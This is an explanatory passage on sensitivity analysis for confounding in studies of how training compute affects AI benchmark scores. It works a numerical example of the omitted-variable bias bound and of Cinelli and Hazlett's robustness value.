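|bias| = SE · √(df · R²_Y · R²_C / (1 − R²_C))

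SE is the standard error of the slope, and df is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. The hidden variable explains a share R²_C of the variation in log compute that the recorded features leave unexplained, and a share R²_Y of the variation in scores that those features and compute leave unexplained.

Suppose a study with one average score per base model estimates that ten times the compute adds 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5 and 50 degrees of freedom. The share of mathematical text in the training data, which developers don't publish, might explain 10% of the remaining variation in compute and 30% of the remaining variation in scores. Omitting it could then inflate the estimate by as much as 1.9 points, which would leave an effect of about 4 points.

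Setting the bias equal to the whole estimate, and the two shares equal to each other, gives the robustness value, a measure developed by the statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t|/√df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, or 4 in the example. RV is then 0.43. A hidden variable that explained equal shares of the remaining variation in compute and in scores would have to explain at least 43% of each to account for the entire effect. Replacing f with f/2 shows that it would have to explain at least 25% of each to account for half the effect.

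A larger sample doesn't make the estimate more robust by this measure. Quadrupling the number of similar base models would roughly double both t and √df, leaving f about the same. Researchers also need a separate calculation for each subject, because mathematical text may explain much more of the variation in mathematics scores than in general reasoning scores.

The formula covers only hidden confounders in a linear model, so selective publication, distillation and errors in the compute figures need separate checks. The most direct check would be to choose a few documented training recipes, publish predicted scores for models trained with ten times the compute, and then train those models.
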